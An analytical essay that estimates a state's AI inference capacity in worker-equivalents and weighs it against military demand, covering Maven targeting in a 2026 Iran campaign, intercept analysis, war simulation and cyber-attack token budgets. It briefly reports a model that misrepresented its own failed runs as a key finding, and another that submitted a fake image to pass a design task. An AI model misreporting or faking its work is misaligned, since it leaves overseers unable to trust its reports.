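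The detailed figures are easier to believe than those in the summary, because Dean's method doesn't account for the arithmetic the chips must do, and the detailed figures require less of it. If the model uses all its parameters for every token, the detailed figures for late 2027 would take about a quarter of the chips' theoretical speed at 4-bit precision, those in the summary about two thirds, and the many-copies extreme almost all of it. Erdil assumes that chips can sustain at most 70% of their theoretical speed.

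Even the detailed figures are optimistic by present standards. They imply 22 million tokens per H100-equivalent per day, half the example's e, from a model ten times as large. They rely on a chip that was hypothetical when Dean wrote and on AI research speeding itself up enormously. Dean calls this part of the forecast uncertain but informed, and describes his even balance between number and speed as naive speculation.

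### Which military work needs speed

Speed is worth the tradeoff when an adversary sets the deadline. Suppose that working out how to contain an intrusion into a military network takes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, each step building on the last. This takes 52 minutes at Vera Rubin's slower setting and about 10 at its faster one. An intruder might do a great deal of damage in those roughly 40 extra minutes. Speed also matters when finding a mobile missile launcher before it moves, or attacking a network whose defenders are responding. If a targeting decision has to come within a minute, a copy writing 32 tokens a second can produce only about 1,900 tokens before the deadline. Guiding an interceptor in its last moments requires corrections within milliseconds, which is too fast for a large language model at any of these speeds.

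Other work divides into pieces that can run in parallel. Translating an archive of intercepted calls or searching millions of lines of code for flaws goes faster with more copies, and it hardly matters whether each piece takes a minute or an hour. Weapons design and war planning fall between the two. Many copies can explore different options at once, but each round depends on the results of the previous one. Once additional copies contribute little, speed becomes more useful, and Dean expects AI research to shift toward faster copies in 2028.

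SemiAnalysis points out that operators of general-purpose chips can use software to shift capacity between fast and bulk service hour by hour, whereas buyers of specialised high-speed chips commit to a ratio when they order. An armed force with general-purpose chips could therefore process archives in peacetime and switch to fast copies in a crisis, although this would reduce its total output when it had the most to do.

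### How fast costs fall

The cost of a given level of AI performance falls quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined benchmark results with archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied each model's prices by the number of tokens it used, to account for models that were cheap per token but used more tokens. In the March 2026 version, the cost of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell five- to tenfold a year.

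Other estimates differ because they measure different things. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of inference has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap between their figures and such estimates partly to recent models using more tokens and partly to their data excluding the early years, when costs fell unusually fast. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that the price of a token halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, with no clear trend for flagship models.

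Only part of the five- to tenfold fall belongs in the equation. Cheaper hardware lets a state buy more chips, which C already counts, and competition that reduces sellers' profits produces no extra tokens. After removing both effects, Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold improvement a year to better algorithms. Some of this raises e, because a smaller model can do the same job, and some lowers k, because the model needs fewer tokens. The threefold gain therefore applies to the ratio e ÷ k, not to each term separately.

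Gains may be slower on military tasks than on benchmarks. Developers often cut costs by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cautions that heavily distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and to be more brittle elsewhere. That brittleness would be harmful when an adversary is trying to confuse the model.

The newest models are the most expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. A state with a breakthrough model would therefore get the least work from each chip at the beginning. If a job needed ten times the state's capacity at first, a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms would bring it within reach in about two years with no new chips. If the state's stock of chips also grew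 2.5-fold a year, as the world's stock does, the wait would be about 14 months.

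## Converting tokens into working copies

The last term in the equation, k, is the number of tokens a model needs to do one person's work for a day. It is harder to estimate than e because it depends on the task as well as the model. OpenAI's GPT-5 might use ten times as many tokens on one hour-long programming job as on another.

### Epoch AI's digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on its chips, counting only tasks that AI could already do. It combined two estimates of OpenAI's output, one based on chips and the other on ChatGPT messages, into a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day. As a rough check, Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day.

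Epoch AI then estimated k in two ways. One starts from the speed of human thought, which it takes to be about 380 words a minute:

380 words × 60 minutes × 8 hours ÷ 0.75 words per token ≈ 240,000 tokens

Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. This treats a GPT-5 token as equal to a token's worth of human thought, which is often wrong. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

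The other way to convert tokens into workers uses tests by the research group METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to models. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a person's eight-hour day of work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives OpenAI the equivalent of 2.4 to 24 million workers.

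Epoch AI combined the two approaches and estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median implies a k of about 2.7 million. Epoch AI calls the calculation speculative.

The METR-based figures also rely on timings of professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Multiplying by eight assumes that a day's work is like eight separate one-hour tasks. A single eight-hour job may take more tokens than that, because the model has more to keep track of and more chances to go wrong.

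### Worker-equivalents in the example state

The example state, with its 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, produces about 43 trillion tokens a day. If all of them went to this kind of work, the METR-based range would give:

- 43 trillion ÷ 8 million ≈ 5 million worker-equivalents
- 43 trillion ÷ 0.8 million ≈ 54 million worker-equivalents

At the speed of human thought, there would be about 180 million working copies. Both s and u are set to 1 in all of these figures, so they cover the whole country's inference capacity, of which the armed forces would get only a fraction.

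If each copy writes 32 tokens a second, the slower of the two speeds measured on Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, 43 trillion tokens a day is enough to keep about 16 million copies running at once. Each copy writes 2.8 million tokens a day, so it does the work of between a third of a person and three and a half people, depending on k.

An older method divides the available computing power by that of a human brain, without counting tokens. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day and that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ a second, which gives about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but it is only about 70 times smaller. In the example state, five chips at 10% utilisation match one brain, so the method gives 200,000 brains. The chips run around the clock while people work eight hours a day, so a fairer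 count is 600,000 worker-equivalents.

The brain method gives low numbers because it allots far more computing to each worker. Eight hours at 10¹⁵ operations a second is about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 27 times the 10¹⁸ or so that a model with 200 billion active parameters needs to process 2.7 million tokens. GPT-5 completed hour-long software tasks with much less computing power than the brain's, which the method requires an AI to match before it can do a person's job. The method may be a better guide to work that current models can't do, if that work needs far larger models. Even then, nobody knows the brain's computing power with any confidence, and Karnofsky's calculation used a tenth of the figure above for each copy.

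### Which tokens to count

Agents make k ambiguous, because each call to the model includes the whole conversation so far, as *FlowPlan* (2026) explains. If each of n steps adds a tokens, the total the model reads is:

**a × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2**

An agent that takes 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each reads about 5 million tokens in total, because it rereads the earlier steps at every new one. Only 100,000 of those tokens are new, and the rest can come from a cache. The job therefore counts as either 100,000 tokens or about 5 million, depending on whether reread tokens are included.

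This repeated reading is one reason agents use so many more tokens than chatbots. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agents working on code used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single question about code. The ratio of input to output tokens also varies widely between systems. In the multi-agent programming system studied in *Tokenomics* (2026), input made up 54% of all tokens, and the system used most of its tokens to refine and check code after the first draft. SemiAnalysis' own coding agents read about 300 tokens for every one they write.

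The software that runs the agent also affects the cost of its work. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a finding that the cost of a completed software feature varied about 2.5-fold depending on this software, for the same model and required standard. It also describes an experiment in which cutting 38% of the tokens that tools returned to an agent raised the bill by 7%, because the agent took extra steps to recover the missing information.

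The example's e of 43 million counts only newly processed tokens, so k should leave out cached ones as well.

### Evidence from 2026

The best recent evidence comes from companies that use agents heavily, although most report spending or total tokens rather than tokens per unit of work. In May 2026, SemiAnalysis was using just under 5 billion tokens per employee per month, or about 240 million per working day, assuming 21 working days a month. More than 90% of the input came from a cache, so at most 24 million tokens per employee per working day were new, including about 0.8 million that the models wrote.

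These figures measure usage per employee, and one employee may have agents doing several people's work, so individual tasks are a better guide to k. SemiAnalysis has published examples of work it gives to agents, such as building financial models and turning spreadsheets into dashboards. Judging by these examples, work that would take an analyst eight hours costs roughly $7 to $30 when agents do it. At the firm's average price of about $1 per million tokens, that is 7 to 30 million tokens, of which about 0.7 to 3 million are new tokens. This is close to the lower half of the METR-based range, but the firm probably chose examples that went well.

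OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how much inference the company's researchers use for harder work. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the 90th-percentile user more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked.

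OpenAI does not give token counts, but these figures allow a rough estimate:

1. A tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day, and the next four tenths at least $600. The average is therefore at least 0.1 × $7,000 + 0.4 × $600 = $940.
2. Dividing by 3.1 gives about $300 for each eight hours that an agent runs.
3. At $1 per million tokens, that is 300 million tokens. If 90% come from a cache, about 30 million are new.

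The price and the cached share come from SemiAnalysis' use of a different company's model, so the result could easily be wrong by a factor of three. An agent running for eight hours may also get more or less done than a person does in a working day. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. If OpenAI's agents are four times as fast, k is about 8 million, rising to about 30 million if failures and waiting cancel out the extra speed.

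| Basis for the estimate | New tokens per worker-day (k) | Worker-equivalents in the example state |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 180 million |
| Analysts' tasks at SemiAnalysis, 2026 | 0.7 to 3 million | 14 to 61 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's software tasks, 2025 | 0.8 to 8 million | 5 to 54 million |
| AI research at OpenAI, 2026 | 8 to 30 million | 1.4 to 5 million |

The METR-based range still looks reasonable for routine technical work, but research-like work probably needs a k at or above the top of that range. All rows use an e of 43 million. An e of 10 million, which suits very long contexts, would reduce the number of workers in each row to about a quarter.

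Spending per person has grown fast, but this does not show that k has risen. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart that shows the median researcher's daily use rising from about $50 in April to $150 in June and $600 in late August. His best guess is that staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also reports that the median number of tokens its researchers' agents wrote rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. Much of this growth probably came from people giving agents more to do. An analyst who mistook it for a rise in k would conclude that the same chips now did far less work.

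### Longer reasoning and fewer copies

A developer can improve a model's results by training it more or by letting it reason for longer on each task. The research Ord cites suggests that, up to a point, ten times more inference on a task can help as much as three to ten times more computing in the first stage of training. Training happens once, but longer reasoning uses extra chip time on every task.

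This led Ord to argue in October 2025 that inference scaling would weaken the immediate effect of a breakthrough. Suppose a new model reaches some level of ability by using 100 times as much inference per task. The chips that trained it can then run only a hundredth as many copies as they could of an equally capable model that owed its ability to training alone. Ord adds that one could instead think of the same number of copies running 100 times slower, which amounts to the same work per day. Amodei's "geniuses" work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so this slowdown would leave them working at human speed at most.

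With a k of 2.7 million, the example state has about 16 million worker-equivalents. If k were a hundred times higher, it would have 160,000. Compute would then limit the pace of a project that needed a million workers, which would otherwise have been possible on the day the model was ready.

Whether k is rising like this is disputed. Ord's December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* examined a METR chart of how the length of task an agent can complete grows with spending. By his reading, GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on tasks that take people 45 minutes, but $120 per hour on two-hour tasks, the same rate METR assumed for a human engineer. All the models eventually reached a point where 10% more spending bought only 1% more task length. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but warned that the chart's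 prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and could be several times too high.

His method probably overstates the cost of typical tasks too. It divides the most an agent may spend on any one task by the length of task the agent completes half the time, but that limit also has to cover much longer tasks. Costs are far lower in METR's records of individual runs. Successive leading models completed tasks near the limit of their ability for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, with no upward trend. Total spending per task rose mainly because the tasks got longer. A hundredfold rise in k therefore doesn't look like normal progress, but it could still happen when a government pushes a new model to its limit on a problem that no earlier model could solve.

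Even then, the rise might not last. Ord describes how a developer can let a model reason at great length, collect its best answers, train the next model to produce answers of that quality with less reasoning, and then repeat the process with the new model. OpenAI reportedly ran its o1 model many times to produce training data for o3. If the method works well, k falls again, although generating the data takes chips away from other work.

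Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have improved the ratio e ÷ k about threefold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold rise in k would take about four years to offset. If the state's stock of chips also grew 2.5-fold a year, the number of workers would return to its original level in a little over two years.

Individual releases can bring larger savings. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave models 21 web-programming tasks, three times each. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs at a total cost of $75, while its predecessor, Fable 5, succeeded in 57 for $146. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a test of computer use and took roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Small models can match older large ones. According to *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, the Chinese model Qwen 3.5-35B matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on selected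 benchmarks at about 3% of the price per input token. The earlier cautions about sellers' profits and brittle small models apply here too.

Whether agents are cheaper than people also depends on how much work goes into a single problem. METR (2026) tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest possible time. From interviews with two frequent contributors, it estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,400 of labour, to speed up training by another 1%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at first made real improvements at lower cost than people, but people became the better value by the time spending reached about $3,000, if not sooner. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, were statistical noise.

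METR compares this to apple picking, where an agent that can reach only the low branches picks quickly at first but gains little from a second round. A flaw in METR's test made the agents look expensive, because they ran so many experiments that the experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, but METR judged that cheaper runs would not have changed the result dramatically. Dividing tokens by k therefore works well for a million separate documents, but it can greatly overstate what a million copies would achieve on one difficult design.

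### The discount for failed and checked work

So far, the calculation has counted every worker-day of output as useful. Epoch AI has tested this assumption on its own work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

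Multiplying W by 0.65 would be a mistake. Hong and colleagues point out that any of these pieces of work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a human employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, so a reader who trusted the report would have been worse off than one who had no report.

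Newer models have not removed the problem. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found in November that none of six recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any of the tasks. However, the remaining tasks are in the test partly because models fail them. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and now partly automates that step.

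If someone or something can tell good work from bad, an operator can keep trying until an attempt succeeds. Let p be the chance that an attempt is acceptable. On average, each success comes with (1 − p) ÷ p failures, and every attempt needs a check:

**tokens per accepted worker-day = tokens for a success + tokens for a failure × (1 − p) ÷ p + tokens for a check ÷ p**

Failures often use more tokens than successes, according to the research reviewed in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, because stuck agents reopen the same files and repeat the same steps. Suppose, hypothetically, that a success takes 3 million tokens, a failure 4 million and a check 0.5 million.

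| Chance that an attempt is acceptable | Tokens per accepted worker-day | Worker-equivalents in the example state |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, with no checks | 3 million | 14 million |
| 50% | 8 million | 5.4 million |
| 20% | 21.5 million | 2 million |

The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success. But a model that fails because it lacks some ability will probably fail again in the same way, and extra tokens won't help. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that using more tokens did not lead to higher success rates. For tasks beyond the model's ability, p is zero, so W is also zero.

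The formula also depends on the checks being right. Using another copy of the model to check takes few resources, but the checker may miss the same things as the worker. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a design task in which GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image of a 3D model. To spot the fake, a checker had to open the project and inspect its geometry, which an AI judge that cannot reliably use the design software would not do. The paper also cites GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, in which an automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

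People are often better judges, but there are far fewer of them. Suppose a reviewer needs an hour to check one worker-day of AI output. Each reviewer could then check the work of eight worker-equivalents a day. The example state's 5 to 54 million worker-equivalents would need roughly 0.7 to 7 million reviewers. An agency with 10,000 reviewers could use only 80,000 worker-equivalents, about 1.5% of the lowest figure. More chips would not help the agency until the AI's work needed less checking.

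People may also need to step in while the model is working, as well as review the finished work. At OpenAI, they did so at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. A government with the same model would need skilled staff to do this, and many would need security clearances.

The discount is smallest for tasks where a computer can check the answer, for example by running a program to see whether a suspected flaw makes it crash. Ord expects such tasks to be among those that gain most from longer reasoning. A state could reasonably use a thousand times as many tokens on one of them as on a routine summary, and discard nearly all the attempts.

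## Estimating demand from intelligence and war planning

On routine technical tasks, the example state's chips could do the work of 5 million to 54 million people. Whether that is far more or far less than the state needs depends on how much work its armed forces have for the chips. The best public evidence of this demand comes from Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. In the first 38 days, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets with the help of an AI system whose token use the Pentagon has partly disclosed.

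### What the Maven Smart System does

The system is the Maven Smart System, a planning platform from the software company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes how it puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. In 2024, the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. A strike goes through roughly four steps:

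1. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
2. An analyst checks what the models have found.
3. The software ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel.
4. A user orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

Language models answer questions in plain English, summarise intelligence reports, draft possible courses of action and look for patterns in thousands of detections from the vision models. Anthropic's Claude did this work during the war on Iran. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, rank them by importance and produce new lists from damage reports within minutes. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic and recruited other suppliers.

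Much of Maven's benefit needs few tokens. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Palantir and Anthropic announced their plan to bring Claude to classified networks only in November 2024, so most of that hundredfold reduction in staff must have come from computer vision and from having the data in one place. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, recalls that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS said that computer vision made targeting ten times faster, and that language models made it another five times faster.

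### The token figures

At one point in the war, daily use of Maven reached about 20 billion tokens, a Pentagon spokesperson told the reporter of Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Peak daily use had risen by 4,425%, which implies an earlier peak of

20 billion ÷ 45.25 ≈ 440 million tokens.

Other measures of activity grew much less, with classified use rising by 89% and unclassified use by 38% from one month to the next. Users may have begun giving the system much longer tasks, or the 20 billion figure may reflect one exceptional day.

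In a speech reported in DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put "agentic workflows" at 894 million tokens a day.

Some commentary treats the 20 billion peak as a daily average. The subheading of the Breaking Defense article refers to "20 billion tokens a day", and a WIRED article quoted in Slashdot's *The Army Is Burning Through Its AI Tokens* applies that rate to the whole 38 days. That would total 760 billion tokens, or about 58 million per target struck. At 894 million a day, the total would be 34 billion, or 2.6 million per target. The true total is probably in between, because most days fell short of the peak and agentic workflows were only part of the use.

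### How many chips the war needed

At the example's rate of 43 million tokens per chip per day, the peak needed

20 billion ÷ 43 million ≈ 465 H100-equivalents,

or about 0.05% of the example state's capacity. The agentic workflows needed 21. If Maven's users were working with very long files, 10 million tokens per chip would be a better assumption, and the peak would have needed 2,000 chips.

At 0.8 to 8 million tokens per worker-day, 20 billion tokens is a day's work for 2,500 to 25,000 people. The Pentagon has not disclosed whether its count includes cached tokens. If it does, and cached tokens make up 90% of the total, as they do at SemiAnalysis, the estimates of chips and equivalent workers both fall to about a tenth.

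The calculation leaves out several things that would raise the number of chips:

- Maven's computer-vision models also need chips, and the token count probably doesn't cover their work on images and video.
- Demand is uneven. If the whole day's use fell within eight hours, the military would need three times as many chips, and keeping half of them idle in reserve would double that.
- Hardware approved for classified work may be older, or split among small networks that cannot fill their batches. At 2% utilisation instead of 10%, the number rises fivefold.
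- A model with a trillion active parameters would need five times as many chips as the example's 200 billion.

Multiplying 465 by 3, 2, 5 and 5 gives about 70,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the example state's capacity. This still excludes the vision models, but every other assumption is unfavourable. Stanley has nevertheless called compute a bottleneck, probably because so few of the country's chips can run classified work.

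However, a shortage of tokens does not necessarily mean a shortage of chips. Washington Technology (2026) reports that the US Army announced unlimited tokens for its staff in May 2026 and that the shared pool was empty by mid-June. According to the WIRED article, an annual Army subscription to one AI tool, Ask Sage, came with 100 million tokens. At the example's rate, a single H100 could produce that many in less than three days, so the limit on that subscription was what the Army had bought.

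### Heavier loads

The wartime peak was low partly because most people used the system lightly. Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), so the peak of 20 billion tokens a day works out to 200,000 to 400,000 per user. SemiAnalysis was using about 240 million per employee per working day in May, at least 600 times as many. Use could therefore grow greatly without any new users, and the number of users is growing too. The Marine Corps expanded its Maven licences on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Two more 45-fold rises would take the peak to about 41 trillion tokens a day, nearly everything the example state can produce.

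If 100,000 military users worked with agents as intensively as SemiAnalysis's staff, they would use up to 2.4 trillion tokens a day, excluding cached ones. Processing these tokens would take about 56,000 H100-equivalents.

Agents could also do work that nobody has time for now, such as reading every intercepted message. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, lists sifting intercepts in several languages among the possible military uses of AI. Volumes are secret, but if an agency collected 10 billion messages a day, averaging 100 tokens each, reading them all once would take 1 trillion tokens a day. That would require about 23,000 chips, and probably fewer because chips process input more efficiently than they generate output. If one message in 1,000 led an agent to search other records, using a million tokens each time, those 10 million investigations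 would take 10 trillion tokens a day, or about 233,000 chips. Following up would take ten times as much compute as reading, so the agency could save far more compute by being more selective about what to investigate than by reading less.

In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. That is 21,000 to 31,000 days of work, depending on whether the analyst takes days off. If AI agents needed 0.8 to 8 million tokens for each of those days, the job would take 400 to 5,800 H100-equivalents. The Pentagon collects far more than Maxar, and if it collects 100 times as much, the range becomes 40,000 to 580,000. These estimates are probably too high, because specialised vision models can discard most images with much less compute. The token range also comes from software tasks, which may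 be a poor guide to reviewing images.

Planners might also want to simulate a war thousands of times before starting it. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "simulating battle scenarios" during the strikes on Iran. Suppose planners simulate 10,000 campaigns a day, each with 50 AI commanders who each make 200 decisions in sequence, using 5,000 tokens of reasoning per decision. Each campaign would use 50 million tokens, and the daily total of 500 billion would require about 12,000 chips.

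Time could be a bigger problem for the planners than the number of chips. At 32 tokens a second, the 200 decisions take almost nine hours, however many campaigns run side by side. A planner who wanted to change the plan and try again would have to wait until the next day. At 161 tokens a second, the wait falls to under two hours, but each chip then produces far fewer tokens in total.

| Load | New tokens per day | H100-equivalents | Share of the example state's capacity |
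|---|---|---|---|
| Peak day of Epic Fury | 20 billion | 465 | 0.05% |
| 10,000 simulated campaigns | 0.5 trillion | 12,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 staff working with agents | 2.4 trillion | 56,000 | 6% |
| Intercepted messages, with follow-up | 11 trillion | 256,000 | 26% |
| Imagery, at 100 times Maxar's 2022 volume | 1.7 to 25 trillion | 40,000 to 580,000 | 4% to 58% |

The four hypothetical loads total between 360,000 and 900,000 H100-equivalents. Armed forces with 1% of the example state's chips, or 10,000, would have about 20 times the compute needed for the Epic Fury peak, but not enough to fully carry any of the four loads. Compute therefore does not limit how fast such a state could do the kind of analysis the United States did in 2026, but it would limit how fast the state could read and watch everything, unless the armed forces got a large share of the country's chips.

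### Where more analysis stops helping

These loads assume that each extra day of analysis is worth having. For finding targets to bomb, the United States may already have passed the point where more analysis is useful. Maven can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. At that rate it could nominate 24,000 a day, about 70 times the average of 340 that US forces struck. They hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, but after three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day (Al-Monitor, 2026). More chips for nominating targets would mainly have lengthened the list of targets not yet struck.

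The military used weapons much faster than industry could replace them. During the war's first four weeks, the Navy launched over 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles, which cost $3.6 million each, and CSIS's *The 850 Tomahawks Launched in Operation Epic Fury* warns that rebuilding the stock will take time. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* reports that Stanley said the war had shown the need to plan operations around a 90-day picture of available munitions.

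Choosing targets well matters more when missiles are scarce, so some kinds of analysis may become more useful as others saturate. An article in Defense One (2026) criticises the use of Maven for putting tactics ahead of strategy, with no "causal mechanism" to link the targets to the aims of the war. Simulated campaigns might help establish that link if the simulated enemy behaves like the real one, which is hard to verify beforehand. Logistics analysis may also become more useful. At the conference Harper covered, Stanley said the department is "really good" at tactical uses but not at connecting its supply chains, back to the earliest suppliers, to prepare for a fight of 90 or 180 days.

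Intelligence collection is a separate limit from compute, because a model can't locate a launcher that no sensor has detected. Air Force Times reports that, in Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. An interviewee in the same article said that automatic targeting in Ukraine finds fewer than half the targets because they are all camouflaged. Newer models are probably more accurate, but running any model again on the same obscured image adds little information.

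Checking the results also takes people. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). If that team had to review all 340 targets in an eight-hour day, ten people would have about 14 minutes for each target and one person would have 84 seconds. Trained targeting staff are also scarce. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, recalled in the Los Angeles Times that he could barely find people for these jobs as early as 2017, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

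### The dispute over targeting errors

On the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, while Iranian state media put the toll at 182. The US military has not formally accepted responsibility, but a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States at fault (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Most accounts agree that outdated intelligence was involved. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder, an analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that was not linked to the official target database.

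How much AI contributed is disputed. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. The RUSI commentary calls the strike a human error but accepts that AI tools almost certainly helped process the target. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blames people, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot such as Claude apparently had no decisive role in choosing the site.

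Later reporting gives AI a larger role. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that, according to officials, the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry identified compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI alongside the outdated intelligence. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Both could be true, since a person can approve a bad recommendation. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, quoted by Klare, fears that approval could become "a mere formality" if people simply trust the machine.

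A shortage of chips probably did not cause the error. If an agent had spent 10 million tokens re-examining each of the 13,000 targets, comparing old and new satellite images and searching public maps for schools, the job would have taken 130 billion tokens, or about 80 H100-equivalents running for 38 days. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that people ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

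Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, which now reassesses the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies. But Maven cannot correct the official databases itself, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), so someone has to act on each flag. If one target in ten raised a flag, staff would have had about 34 flags to resolve each day at the war's average pace. At 1,000 nominations an hour, they would have 2,400 a day.

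## Estimating demand from cyber operations and weapons design

Cyber operations and weapons design could occupy almost any number of chips. Extra chips add little to intelligence analysis once agents have read the day's intercepted messages and followed up the suspicious ones, but a search for flaws in an adversary's software, or for a better missile, has no such end point. An agent that finds nothing can try again or work for longer, and with ten times as many tokens it may solve a problem that it fails to solve today. Computers can also check many of the results, so failed attempts take little effort to discard. The hard part of estimating demand is therefore deciding when further attempts stop being worthwhile.

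### How success rises with the token budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much extra tokens help on hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. It gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

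Many short attempts use fewer tokens than long ones on any problem that a short attempt can solve. In AISI's illustration, 2-million-token attempts would need about 40 million tokens per success, while 50-million-token attempts could need up to 167 million. However, agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Larger token budgets also let agents complete longer tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the tasks that the best models could reliably complete from about 2 hours of expert work to 14. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model could finish one simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. In tests on two simulated networks, AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%,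 with no sign of levelling off. As of February 2026, the best single attempt on the larger network had completed 22 of its 32 steps. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

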